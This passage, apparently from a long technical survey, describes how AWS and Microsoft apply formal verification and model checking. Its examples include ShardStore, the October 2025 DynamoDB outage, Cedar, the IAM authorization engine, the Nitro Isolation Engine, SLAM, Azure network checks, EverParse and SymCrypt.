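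Because a crash may legitimately lose recent writes, the engineers loosened the comparison for crashes by extending the models to specify which data ShardStore may lose. For concurrent operations, they used two model checkers that work on the code itself. Loom explores every interleaving of small pieces of code. Shuttle, which AWS wrote, samples interleavings at random in tests too large for Loom.

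Loom caught a race much like the one in the table of plans. One task wrote a new block of index data to disk but hadn't yet recorded a pointer to it. A second task, which frees disk space, found no pointer to the block, so it discarded the block. The first task then recorded a pointer to data that no longer existed. The fix was to lock that area of the disk until the pointer was recorded.

The checks kept 16 issues out of production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving concurrency. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* (2021) is too generous in describing the approach as giving nearly all the benefits of formal proof. Bornholt and colleagues themselves warn that a passing check doesn't mean the code is correct. In one case, every test used such a large cache that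 the code for fetching data missing from the cache hardly ran. A reviewer found a bug there by reading the code, and the tests found it only after the engineers made the cache smaller. The team also had no effective automated check for crashes during concurrent operations.

The reference models have a big advantage over a separate design model because they are written in Rust, the same language as ShardStore, and engineers also use them as stand-ins for real components in ordinary tests. Anyone who changes the code without updating the model is likely to break the build.

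Deterministic simulation also tests real code. It runs a whole distributed system in a single thread on one machine, with a simulator controlling the timing, the order of messages and every other source of randomness. Engineers can make a server fail at an exact point in a protocol and replay the same run. The simulator can also try random orders, or all of them when the test is small enough. Brooker and Desai report that AWS uses it widely, although many experienced developers who join the company have never come across it.

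### The outage of October 2025

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, could no longer connect to DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that manages DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate the service's name into internet addresses. A Planner issues plans for these records, and three Enactors in separate locations apply them. Each Enactor checks once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

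One Enactor fell far behind. By the time it installed its plan, another had installed a much newer one and begun deleting old plans. The clean-up deleted the plan that the slow Enactor had just made active again, which left DynamoDB's DNS name with no addresses.

The next update should have repaired this, but it failed. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained in a talk (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*) that every update also had to point a rollback record at the plan most recently in use. That plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle a missing plan, so each update failed as a whole. Engineers had to step in and restored the records at 2:25 a.m.

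DynamoDB was the first big success for TLA+ at Amazon, so TLA+ users soon asked why the language hadn't prevented the 2025 East-1 outage. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (2025), a discussion on the TLA+ mailing list, Markus Kuppe cited a 2022 paper in which Amazon said it had specified DynamoDB's core replication protocol. Felipe Oliveira Carvalho replied to the original question that using TLA+ in DynamoDB doesn't mean checking everything with it. Howard later confirmed that the DNS software had no formal model.

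A model of the system as it ran on the night of the outage exposes the bug. Younas (2025) built such a model from AWS's description, with one Planner and two Enactors, in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. The model checker Spin found a violation after storing about 23,000 states, and Younas removed the race by making the critical statements execute as a single step. Demirbas's TLA+ model produces essentially the same failure. Both men already knew which bug they were looking for, and Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight.

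After the outage, Howard's team at Amazon wrote a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The original design turned out to be correct, but small changes to the implementation over the years had introduced the race condition. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model written at design time would not have caught the bug, and Howard said much the same.

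A model could have helped if engineers had updated it with each change, which Newcombe and colleagues considered one of the main benefits of having one. But these changes were details that engineers may not have thought worth modelling. Checks tied to the code, like ShardStore's, are better suited to this kind of drift, but even they might have missed a race that occurred only if one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row.

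Howard's team also gave Amazon Q the model and the production code and asked where they differed. Some of the differences were harmless simplifications in the model, and others led to the race. The engineers fixed the code, repeated the comparison, and had the fix running in every region by 28 October. A language model's comparison doesn't prove that code and model agree, but it takes much less work than a proof and may make it practical to keep old models up to date.

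The DNS software is part of DynamoDB's control plane, which configures the service rather than handling customers' data. Amazon's published successes are mostly with software that handles that data. Bornholt and colleagues had no complete reference model for some of ShardStore's control-plane operations. Marc Brooker discusses the difficulty of applying these methods to control planes in the Antithesis podcast episode *Scaling Correctness*.

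### Metastable failures

The outage also exposed a problem in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, that fixing the race would not have fixed. EC2 kept failing to launch new machines for hours after DynamoDB recovered. The software that manages EC2's physical servers needs a current lease on each one, and many leases had expired during the outage. It now had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running it, and by 5:28 a.m. the software had leases on all the servers again.

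This resembles what researchers call a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the problem is gone. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 600. If replies become slow, clients send each request three times, so 1,800 arrive every second. The server can't keep up, replies stay slow, and the clients keep retrying. Even if new requests drop to 400 a second, 1,200 still arrive. The server recovers only when new requests fall below about 333 a second.

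Brooker and Desai note that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into safety or liveness. The server never gives a wrong answer and may eventually answer every request, so both kinds of property can hold while the service is useless to its customers. An engineer could specify a maximum response time as a safety property, but Newcombe and colleagues explain that AWS's disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee one. In 2015 they knew of no practical way to predict these failures from a model.

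AWS has since turned to simulations that estimate how a system behaves under load, some of which reuse existing TLA+ and P models. A model with probabilities attached to its steps can show how often replies will be late as well as whether they arrive. Brooker and Desai say that the tools are still at an early stage and that modelling a system's stability is complex and expensive.

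## Amazon's authorization engine and virtual machine isolation: proving production code

Checking a design and testing the code thoroughly can still miss a bug in the code customers depend on. Brooker and Desai name two areas, authorization and virtualization, where lighter methods may not be enough and a proof can be worth the considerable effort. A flaw in authorization can let a stranger read a customer's files, and one in virtualization can let a program on a shared server read another customer's memory.

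### Cedar

In 2023, AWS introduced Cedar, an open-source language in which developers write access rules for their own applications. Cedar is separate from the IAM policies that control access to AWS itself, but it follows the same basic rule, with permit and forbid policies in place of Allow and Deny statements.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, illustrate the language with three policies for TinyTodo, a small application for managing task lists:

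1. Permit users to do anything to a list that they own.
2. Permit users to read a list if they belong to its readers or its editors.
3. Forbid interns from creating lists.

Interns can't create lists even if the developers later add a policy that permits everyone to do so.

Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for software to analyse. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced it, explains that they balanced its features so that policies have a sound and complete translation into logic. A solver that compares two sets of policies therefore can't overlook a real difference or report one that doesn't exist. The formulas are also decidable, which means that some procedure always reaches an answer, though it may be slow.

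Suppose a developer splits policy 2 into one policy for readers and another for editors. The two versions look equivalent but give different results for a list that has editors and no "readers" attribute. When a policy refers to a missing attribute, its evaluation fails and Cedar ignores that policy. Cedar therefore ignores all of the original policy 2, so the editors can't read the list, but after the split it ignores only the policy for readers, and the editors can read the list.

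This behaviour also makes spelling mistakes dangerous. If a developer types "resource.pwner" instead of "resource.owner" in a forbid policy, Cedar drops the prohibition. Cedar therefore includes a validator that checks policies against a schema, which describes the application's data. Evaluating a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, provided the requests also fit the schema.

### A proved model next to tested code

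The developers wrote Cedar's core twice. One version is an executable model, which they kept short and readable so that people could treat it as the specification. They wrote it first in Dafny and later in Lean. The other is the production code in Rust, which adds optimisations and helpful error messages.

The Lean models described by Disselkoen and colleagues have 1,673 lines, and the proofs have another 5,714. The production Rust code has 15,693 lines, but 4,114 of them are a parser for policy text, which has no model. Without the parser, the production code is about seven times as long as the models. The Lean project's figure of about ten times includes the parser.

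The proofs show that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and that the order of the policies never matters. To save time, Cedar evaluates only the policies relevant to a request, and another proof shows that this never changes the decision. The validator's guarantee was the hardest to prove. The validator's model has 532 lines, and its proofs have 4,686.

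None of this directly proves anything about the Rust code. The team considered verifying it directly, but found that tools for verifying Rust couldn't handle much of the standard library and would have forced engineers to write less natural code. Another option was to translate a Lean program into C and run that, but few developers know Lean, and tracing a failure through generated C would have been difficult.

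The developers chose differential testing instead. Each day a tool generates millions of policies, requests and sets of application data, runs both versions on them and looks for disagreements. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that by 2026 Cedar was running about 100 million of these tests a night. Random policies mostly refer to users and attributes that don't exist, so they test little except error handling. The developers therefore generate a schema first, then data, policies and requests that fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false". A new generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

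Disselkoen and colleagues report 25 bugs found by the two methods together.

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the validator's model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust authorizer with its model | 6 |
| Comparing the Rust validator with its model | 4 |
| Printing or formatting a policy and reading it back | 8 |
| Checking that accepted policies never cause type errors | 3 |

Some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the model, such as rejecting "::", a valid internet address. Others arose because nobody had settled how to measure the length of a string. A country's flag emoji is one symbol on the screen, two characters in the Unicode standard and eight bytes in a common encoding. An early version of Cedar could report a string's length, but the model and the Rust code counted differently, so the team dropped the feature.

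Proofs and tests caught different problems. One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which the tests were very unlikely to generate. The tests also covered the parser, which the team had not proved anything about.

The team also lists nine bugs that the tests missed. Most were in code the tests didn't reach or involved malformed input the tests didn't generate. In the most worrying case, the Rust evaluator implemented the operation "in" incorrectly. That operation determines whether a user belongs to a group, so policies 2 and 3 in the TinyTodo example depend on it. The developers have fixed the bug, but it shows why a talk summary from AWS (2024) goes too far in calling Cedar a "proven-correct" language, since the proofs are about the model and not the Rust code that applications run.

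### Replacing the engine behind every AWS request

Zelkova analyses what IAM policies allow in general. AWS went further with the engine that applies those policies to decide whether to allow each request. This engine serves more than 200 services and handles over a billion requests a second. After about a decade of use, the maintainers of the old Java engine found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change wouldn't alter some customer's access. In 2019 they decided that reviews and tests no longer gave enough assurance.

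*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes the four years of work that followed. Verifiers for Java struggled with the old code's exceptions and mutable data, so the team wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it into Java. The new engine had to make the same decisions as the old one.

The engineers began by writing a specification of what the old engine did, based on its code and documentation. The rule for combining Allow and Deny statements takes only a few lines, but details such as pattern matching take more work. Under the specification, a text matches a pattern that starts with an asterisk if the asterisk stands for nothing and the rest of the pattern matches the text, or if the asterisk absorbs the first character and the same pattern matches what remains.

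People can easily check this definition, but running it may take exponential time because it follows both possibilities at every step. The production version uses a loop whose running time grows at worst with the square of the input's length. Dafny proves that the two versions give the same answer for every pattern and every text. The fast version takes 220 lines of Dafny, 111 of which exist only to help the proof.

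The team proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including that a Deny always overrides an Allow and that two asterisks in a row mean the same as one. A lemma that fails can reveal a mistake in the specification, but lemmas can't show that the specification matches the old engine in every detail. So the team also ran both on generated policies and requests, and found 13 differences in an early version.

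The finished implementation has 2,751 lines of Dafny, with 11,570 lines of specification and proof. A further 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard library behaves. Dafny accepts these descriptions without proof, so they are trusted assumptions.

Keeping the proofs working was also difficult. Dafny relies on SMT solvers, and as with Zelkova's queries, a change that doesn't affect a formula's meaning can make a solver much slower. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed some releases by up to 14 days. The team began measuring how much the solver's effort varied from run to run and rewrote the least stable proofs to give the solver less to search through. The number of unstable proof steps fell from 41 to 4, but the rewritten proofs were longer, growing from 300 lines to 1,100 in the module that handles strings.

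Dafny already had a compiler that produced Java, but the output was hard to read and could be slow, so the team wrote another for a restricted part of the language. The new compiler translates almost line by line, so experts on the old engine could review the Java without learning Dafny. Nobody has proved this compiler correct, but the engineers compared its output with that of Dafny's standard compilers on random programs and fixed several bugs they found.

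### A quadrillion comparisons

Throughout 2023 the new engine ran in "shadow mode". It received copies of real requests and computed its own decisions, while the old engine's decisions still took effect. The team began with 0.1% of requests and gradually raised the share to 100%.

The comparison exposed seven more mismatches, all in the specification. In one case the engineers had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, thinking nobody would need them. As a result, the new engine gave some wrong answers even though every proof about it was valid. For example, if a policy allows access until half a second past noon, the old engine refuses a request that arrives 0.7 seconds past noon, but an engine without milliseconds treats both times as noon and allows it.

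The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) requests, which is about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. In talks, AWS puts the number at "quadrillions". AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and ran the old one in shadow mode for another month without finding a difference.

Chakarov and colleagues argue that this gives more assurance than Cedar's method, because a proof connects the new engine's implementation to its specification. That seems right, although both systems also rely on tests. Tests connect the new engine's specification to the old engine, so the two engines could still decide differently on a rare kind of request that never arrived during the comparison. The new engine was also supposed to reproduce any consistent mistake in the old one.

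Chakarov and colleagues report that the average time per decision fell by 65% across all services. A decision that took 100 microseconds would now take 35, hence their "threefold" improvement. The talk summary's "65% performance improvement" presumably refers to the same average. On four busy services, between a week before the switch and a week after it, the average fell by 69% and the time within which 99.9% of decisions finish fell by 85%.

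AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, by Byron Cook, calls the new engine "50% faster" without defining the measure. That usually means 1.5 times the speed, which would reduce 100 microseconds to about 67, a much smaller gain than the technical paper reports. The technical paper's figures are more useful because it explains what they measure.

Cook also argues that verified code is often faster than the code it replaces, partly because proofs let engineers attempt riskier optimisations. The team's work on the new engine supports this explanation. During shadow testing, they made several optimisations, proved each one correct and never saw one change a decision. But the first version was already faster than the old engine before those optimisations, and a careful rewrite without proofs might have been too. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is a clearer example. Brooker and Desai report that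 engineers raised its throughput on Amazon's Graviton2 processor by up to 94% and proved the new code correct with the proof assistant HOL Light.

### Separating virtual machines

A cloud provider usually runs several customers' virtual machines on one physical server. Each virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a separate computer, and software called a hypervisor isolates the guests from one another.

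AWS has used proofs on part of Firecracker, the software that runs virtual machines for its Lambda and Fargate services. Each virtual machine, or guest, uses emulated network cards and disks through a protocol called virtio. Brooker and Desai consider this the most complex interaction between an untrusted guest and the trusted host, since a malicious guest can send the host any data. Firecracker's engineers used Kani, a model checker for Rust code, to prove key properties of this boundary. Kani checks every value the guest's input could take, so the engineers don't have to anticipate particular attacks.

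The Nitro Hypervisor had kept virtual machines apart on EC2, AWS's main virtual machine service, since 2017. But it also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and it had not been designed for verification. Engineers therefore moved the isolation work into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS announced in December 2025. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the idea to John Rushby, who in 1981 proposed a "separation kernel" that only enforces boundaries and leaves the remaining decisions to other software.

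The hypervisor still decides which guests to start and how much memory each receives, but it can no longer access a guest's data directly. It must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting. The engine also controls the tables that translate each guest's memory addresses into locations in the server's physical memory. If a bug caused the hypervisor to request a page of memory for one guest that another was already using, the engine should reject the request.

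### Proving the engine's Rust code

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. They used only a subset, µRust ("micro Rust"), which excludes features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which function to call while it runs. They then defined the meaning of µRust in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

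Each function has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. Under one contract, if a running virtual processor sends a request to be switched on, the engine must return the error "already on" and leave everything else unchanged. The contracts also require each function to finish without crashing or misusing memory.

When a program uses pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, it is awkward to prove in ordinary logic that a write leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose pointer q leads to a cell containing 3. If the program writes 5 through another pointer p, q still leads to 3 only if p and q lead to different cells, and a large program has many such pairs. Separation logic has a special "and" for facts about separate parts of memory. From "p leads to 1 and, separately, q leads to 3", its rules immediately give "p leads to 5 and, separately, q leads to 3" after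 the write. A proof about a function therefore only needs to mention the memory that the function uses.

The tools check a function against its contract by working backwards from the postcondition to compute the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the function to succeed. Suppose a program adds y to x and then doubles x, and the result must be at most 100. Before the doubling, x must be at most 50, so before the addition, x + y must be at most 50. If the contract promises that x is at most 20 and y at most 30, that condition holds and the program meets its contract. The same method requires every sum to fit in the processor's integers, a requirement that the textbook binary search violated.

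The team guided the proofs in Isabelle/HOL with help from automated search. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, his December announcement to researchers, that the team separately used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to prove the correctness of the locks that stop processor cores from interfering with one another.

Mulligan puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines. By the engine's general release in June 2026 they had grown to 330,000, which Amazon Science compares to the scale of the seL4 project. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on why Amazon chose the tool, much of the count is descriptions of the processor, the Rust code and the required properties rather than proof steps. Isabelle could recheck the quarter-million-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, so rerunning the proofs after a change takes little time, although repairing them may take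 much more work.

### What another guest can learn

A contract describes what one function does in a single run, but confidentiality requires comparing two runs. An outside observer must not be able to tell them apart if they differ only in a guest's private data.

Amazon Science explains this with two machines, each with one public and one private register (a small storage slot in a processor). The observer sees only the public register. Both machines run the same program, which sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1.

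| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Before: public register | 0 | 0 |
| Before: private register | 0 | 1 |
| After: public register | 0 | 1 |

At the start, the observer can't distinguish the machines. After the program runs, their public registers differ, so the observer can work out what the private registers contained, even though the program never copied the private value anywhere.

The engine's proof shows that if two states look the same to the observer, they still look the same after any step the proof covers, and therefore after any sequence of those steps. For this to hold, the engine has to erase the memory of a guest that shuts down before giving it to another guest. Otherwise, two runs with different data in that memory would look different to the second guest, and the proof would fail.

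The theorem makes exceptions for information that a guest is allowed to reveal. A separate integrity theorem shows that operations on one guest don't affect the private state of another.

### What the proofs cover and who can check them

Mulligan wrote in the announcement that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Later descriptions are narrower. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, which accompanied the June 2026 release, Saidi describes the proofs as covering only the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues on the project team add power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults and other interruptions to that list.

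The team has not yet covered the management of PCI devices, such as network cards and disks, or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to guests. The PCI gap matters for isolation because some of these devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. seL4's proofs assume that no device does so.

Saidi also lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the things the proofs assume to be correct.

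AWS calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but most of the hypervisor remains unverified. The design reduces the risk, since the unverified part can reach guests' data only through the engine. Columbia Engineering (2021) had already announced SeKVM, a hypervisor with a mathematical proof of security, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing. Amazon Science makes the narrower claim that Nitro is the first such hypervisor in a commercial cloud. For now, the engine protects only machines with the Graviton5 processor. Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* reported that these machines were available in four regions at release.

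Outsiders can inspect Cedar much more easily than the isolation engine. Cedar's Lean models, proofs, Rust code and tests are all public, so anyone can rerun them. Saidi wrote in June 2026 that AWS planned to make the isolation engine's source code and proofs available to third parties for review, which may mean selected reviewers rather than the public. AWS has released AutoCorrode, the team's library of proof tools, which includes µRust and worked examples, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoCorrode*. The agenda for a 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming-language conference, included exercises based on the engine's proofs.

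These let researchers judge the method but not confirm the theorem about the engine that AWS runs. AWS has also published a white paper on the engine's design and assumptions. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) includes this white paper in a list of independent validation for Nitro, although AWS wrote it. The list also includes a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, completed more than two years before AWS announced the engine.

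## Microsoft: device drivers, data-centre networks and cryptographic code

Microsoft applied formal verification to commercial software about a decade before Amazon did, starting with device drivers. A driver is a program that lets Windows control a piece of hardware, such as a network card. Hardware makers write many of these drivers, and a bug in one that runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, can crash the whole computer. Researchers at Microsoft built a model checker for C code called SLAM, and in 2002 the Windows division formed a team to turn it into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV). Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) review the work in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*. Their acknowledgements include Byron Cook, who later founded Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group.

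### Reducing a driver to true and false

SLAM checks rules about how a driver may call Windows. One rule is that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. A compiler can't check this because the rule depends on what the driver did earlier. Take a piece of code with three steps:

1. If x > 0, acquire the lock.
2. Copy some data.
3. If x > 0, release the lock.

A 32-bit number x has more than four billion possible values, and a real driver has many such variables. SLAM therefore builds a simplified program with the same branches, loops and procedure calls, but with only true-or-false variables. At first the only variable is "the lock is held". Since the simplified program doesn't track x, it can take either branch of each "if". The model checker finds a path that skips step 1 and then runs step 3, which releases a lock that the driver doesn't hold.

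SLAM then uses a solver to test whether the real program could follow this path. That would require x to be zero or less at step 1 and greater than zero at step 3. Step 2 doesn't change x, so no value of x can meet both conditions, and the alarm is false. SLAM adds "x > 0" as a second true-or-false variable and tries again. Now steps 1 and 3 are either both run or both skipped, and the checker finds no violation. This proves that the program follows the rule for every value of x.

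The technique is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It works because the simplified program can do everything the real one can, and usually more, so a rule that holds for the simplified program also holds for the real one. But the process may never end, because each false alarm can add another variable to the simplified program.

SLAM first used the Simplify solver and later switched to Z3. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner developed Z3 at Microsoft Research and described it in a 2008 paper. De Moura later created Lean.

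Drivers suited SLAM well. Most of the rules are about the order of calls, so a few true-or-false variables are usually enough to check them. Drivers are also fairly small, and the largest of the 100 in one test had about 30,000 lines. Thousands of drivers use the same Windows interfaces, so a rule written once can be checked on all of them.

### Who wrote the rules

The SDV team wrote the first rules with help from experts on the driver interfaces, tested them on drivers with planted bugs, and refined them after running them on real drivers. A senior manager said at the time that writing a rule required a PhD. In 2007 the team drew up guidelines, and software engineers and summer interns began writing rules too. SDV 2.0, released with Windows 7 in 2009, had more than 210 rules, of which verification experts had written only 60.

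The team also had to write a simplified model of Windows, because a driver runs only when Windows calls it, and then calls Windows in turn. A pass is reliable only if the model allows everything Windows might do.

While Microsoft was designing a new driver interface, WDF, the SDV team worked on the rules for it. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface. SDV later performed better on WDF drivers than on those using the older interface, WDM. About 98% of the defects it reported in WDF drivers were real bugs, compared with 90% for WDM. It failed to reach a verdict on 0.04% of checks for WDF drivers and 3.5% for WDM drivers.

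During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, which is good evidence that SDV caught bugs the other tools missed. But Ball and colleagues had no reliable figures for drivers written by other companies. SLAM also couldn't handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and it checked only sequential code, so it would miss races between threads.

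Microsoft has since dropped SDV. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*, the driver kit for Windows 24H2 doesn't include it, and developers who still want it have to download a kit from October 2023. In the *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, Microsoft's driver kit team names CodeQL as the main replacement for SDV. CodeQL treats code as a database that developers can search with queries. Microsoft's hardware certification programme now requires it, according to *Code Analysis for Drivers*. CodeQL can find many kinds of bugs, but a query that finds nothing isn't the kind of proof that SLAM could give.

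### Azure's firewalls

Z3 found another use in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure's routers and firewalls filter traffic with access control lists. Unlike the statements in an AWS access policy, the rules in these lists depend on their order. The device applies the first rule that matches a packet, and refuses the packet if none does. Bjørner and Jayaraman (2015), in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure*, describe SecGuru, a tool that translates the lists into formulas for Z3. Here is a shortened version of their example:

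1. Permit any traffic to 171.64.64.0/20.
2. Deny traffic to port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing.
3. Permit any traffic to 171.64.0.0/15.

SecGuru turns this list into a formula: if the destination is in the first range, allow; otherwise, if the port is 445, refuse; otherwise, if the destination is in the second range, allow; otherwise, refuse. It then compares the formula with a "contract", Azure's term for a specification of what a device should do. Suppose the contract is that no traffic reaches port 445. Z3 searches for a packet that the list allows and the contract forbids, and finds one addressed to port 445 at 171.64.64.1, because rule 1 applies before rule 2. A comment in the original list marks rule 1 as a deliberate exception, so the engineers would need to correct the contract, not the list.

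SecGuru groups bad packets into ranges, rather than reporting a single one, so that engineers can see how large a problem is. By 2015 it was making more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking 150 to 600 milliseconds. It raised about one alert a day, typically covering about 16,000 addresses with the wrong access. SecGuru can also compare two lists and show which packets they treat differently. Engineers used the tool while cutting an old corporate list from about 3,000 rules to 1,000, and the change caused no outages.

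### Checking each router separately

A routing table determines where a router sends each packet next. Whether the packet arrives depends on every router along the way, but the tables keep changing, and it is hard to capture them all at the same moment. *Validating Datacenters at Scale* (Jayaraman et al., 2019) explains how Azure avoids this problem. A tool called RCDC (Reality Checker for Data Centers) derives a contract for each device from the network's intended layout and checks the devices separately, many at a time.

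The layout of Azure's data centres makes this possible. Each rack of machines has a router called a host leaf. Routers called cluster spines connect the racks in a cluster, and data-centre spines connect the clusters. A packet bound for another cluster should go up from its host leaf to a cluster spine and then to a data-centre spine, then down to a spine in the destination's cluster and on to the right host leaf. If every router forwards packets this way, they arrive in four hops and can't loop, so nobody has to examine all the tables together.

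Local checks also find errors that haven't caused trouble yet. Several routers usually do the same job, so traffic may still get through when all but one are misconfigured, and users notice only when that one fails. One of Azure's contracts therefore requires routers in the same layer of a cluster to treat that cluster's addresses exactly the same way.

Bjørner and Jayaraman reported that Azure checked about 500 gigabytes of routing tables a day in 2015. According to Jayaraman and colleagues, by 2019 Azure was checking planned changes before making them as well as monitoring the live network. Another set of contracts covers BGP, the protocol networks use to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. For example, a router should reject an announcement for addresses that don't belong to the network making it.

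Bjørner and Jayaraman say that engineers can act on every alert, which is unusual for a tool that analyses configurations or code. A clean result also lets engineers rule out a configuration error during an outage. But they acknowledge that their contracts depend on Azure's regular layout and so wouldn't suit every network. The checks also cover only a router's table, so they wouldn't catch a hardware fault that made the router ignore the table.

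### Messages from virtual machines

Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, faces the same threat from malicious guests as Amazon's Firecracker does. Its virtual switch parses network messages from guests, working out where each field starts and whether its value is valid. Programmers usually write parsing code by hand in C, and a single missing check can expose the whole machine.

Microsoft replaced much of this code with parsers from EverParse, a tool that came out of Project Everest. Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria led the project to build verified software for secure web connections. It also produced HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library that Mozilla, Python and Linux have used. To use EverParse, a programmer describes a message format in a language called 3D. The tool generates a parser and a proof in F\*, a programming language designed for proofs, and then produces C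 code. According to Microsoft's paper *EverParse*, the proof shows that the parser never reads outside its memory and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description.

The tool also checks the description. Suppose a message contains two unsigned 32-bit numbers, and the second must exceed the first by at least 17. A programmer might write "second − first ≥ 17". If the first number is 5 and the second is 3, the subtraction wraps round from −2 to 4,294,967,294, so the invalid message passes. F\* rejects the description until the programmer first requires the second number to be at least as large as the first.

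A guest and the host may also share the memory that holds a message, which could let the guest change the message after the host has checked it. For example, the host could approve a length of 100, and the guest could then change it to 10,000 before the host reads it again. The parsers prevent this by never reading the same byte twice, and the proof covers this property too. Changing a byte before the host reads it has the same effect as sending the new value from the start.

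*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 5,000 lines of 3D produced more than 23,000 lines of C for the virtual switch. Microsoft required the new parsers to add no more than 2% to the processor time per byte. They met that limit and were sometimes slightly faster than the old code because they made fewer copies. Fuzzing found no bugs in them. Several fuzzers stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their malformed messages before they reached the code behind the parsers. The team has since used the formal descriptions to help the fuzzers generate valid messages.

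Swamy and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't cover the rest of the virtual switch. The format descriptions could also be wrong, especially since some of the formats were proprietary and had changed over many years. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) notes that Microsoft's use has centred on fairly flat message formats, and presents a new library for more complex ones, including some in which a structure can contain others of the same kind.

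### SymCrypt

EverParse generates C code for product teams, based on proofs in a language that few of their engineers know. Microsoft's newer work on cryptography starts from code that its engineers write themselves. In June 2025 the company announced that it was using Rust to rewrite SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, Azure Linux and Xbox, and would verify the new code in Lean.

Rust makes the proofs easier. In C, a proof often has to show that two pointers don't point to the same memory, which may depend on code elsewhere. Rust's compiler rules out such overlap for references that can change data. Aeneas uses this guarantee to translate Rust into simple mathematical functions in Lean. For example, a Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes one array and returns another. Cedar's developers had found the tools for verifying Rust too limited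 for their code, but the SymCrypt team can verify Rust as its engineers wrote it.

The specification for each algorithm comes from its published standard. In the encryption scheme ML-KEM, one important step transforms a list of 256 numbers by repeatedly replacing a pair, a and b, with a + zb and a − zb, where z is a constant that changes from pair to pair. All the arithmetic is modulo 3,329, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3,329. The product zb can be as large as 3,328 × 3,328, or about 11 million, but the Rust code stores each number in 16 bits, which can't hold anything above 65,535. The code must therefore reduce these products without overflowing, and it also has faster versions for particular processors. The Lean specification follows the standard's loops using ordinary mathematical numbers. A theorem shows that the Rust function gives the same result as the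 specification for every valid list.

The specification can also run as a program, so engineers test it against the standard's official examples. This should catch many copying mistakes, perhaps including ones like the wrong ML-KEM constant that Kobeissi found in libcrux.

In 2026 Microsoft released complete proofs for its Rust versions of ML-KEM and SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of data. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that this code is in the preview builds of Windows for volunteer testers. The team is extending the work to other algorithms, including AES-GCM, which protects much of the world's internet traffic. AI agents now write many of the proofs, and Lean checks them.

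The team still has to trust hand-written Lean descriptions of some special processor instructions, as well as Aeneas's translation and the Rust compiler. The proofs don't cover timing leaks, so Microsoft is extending a fuzzing tool, Revizor, to look for them in the compiled code.

### Splitting up the training of a language model

Training a large language model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), so engineers must divide each calculation among them. A mistake in this division may not crash the training run, which can continue for weeks with slightly wrong numbers. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 such bugs in three widely used or recent training frameworks. Their tool, developed at Microsoft Research Asia and two American universities, checks whether the divided calculation is equivalent to the original.

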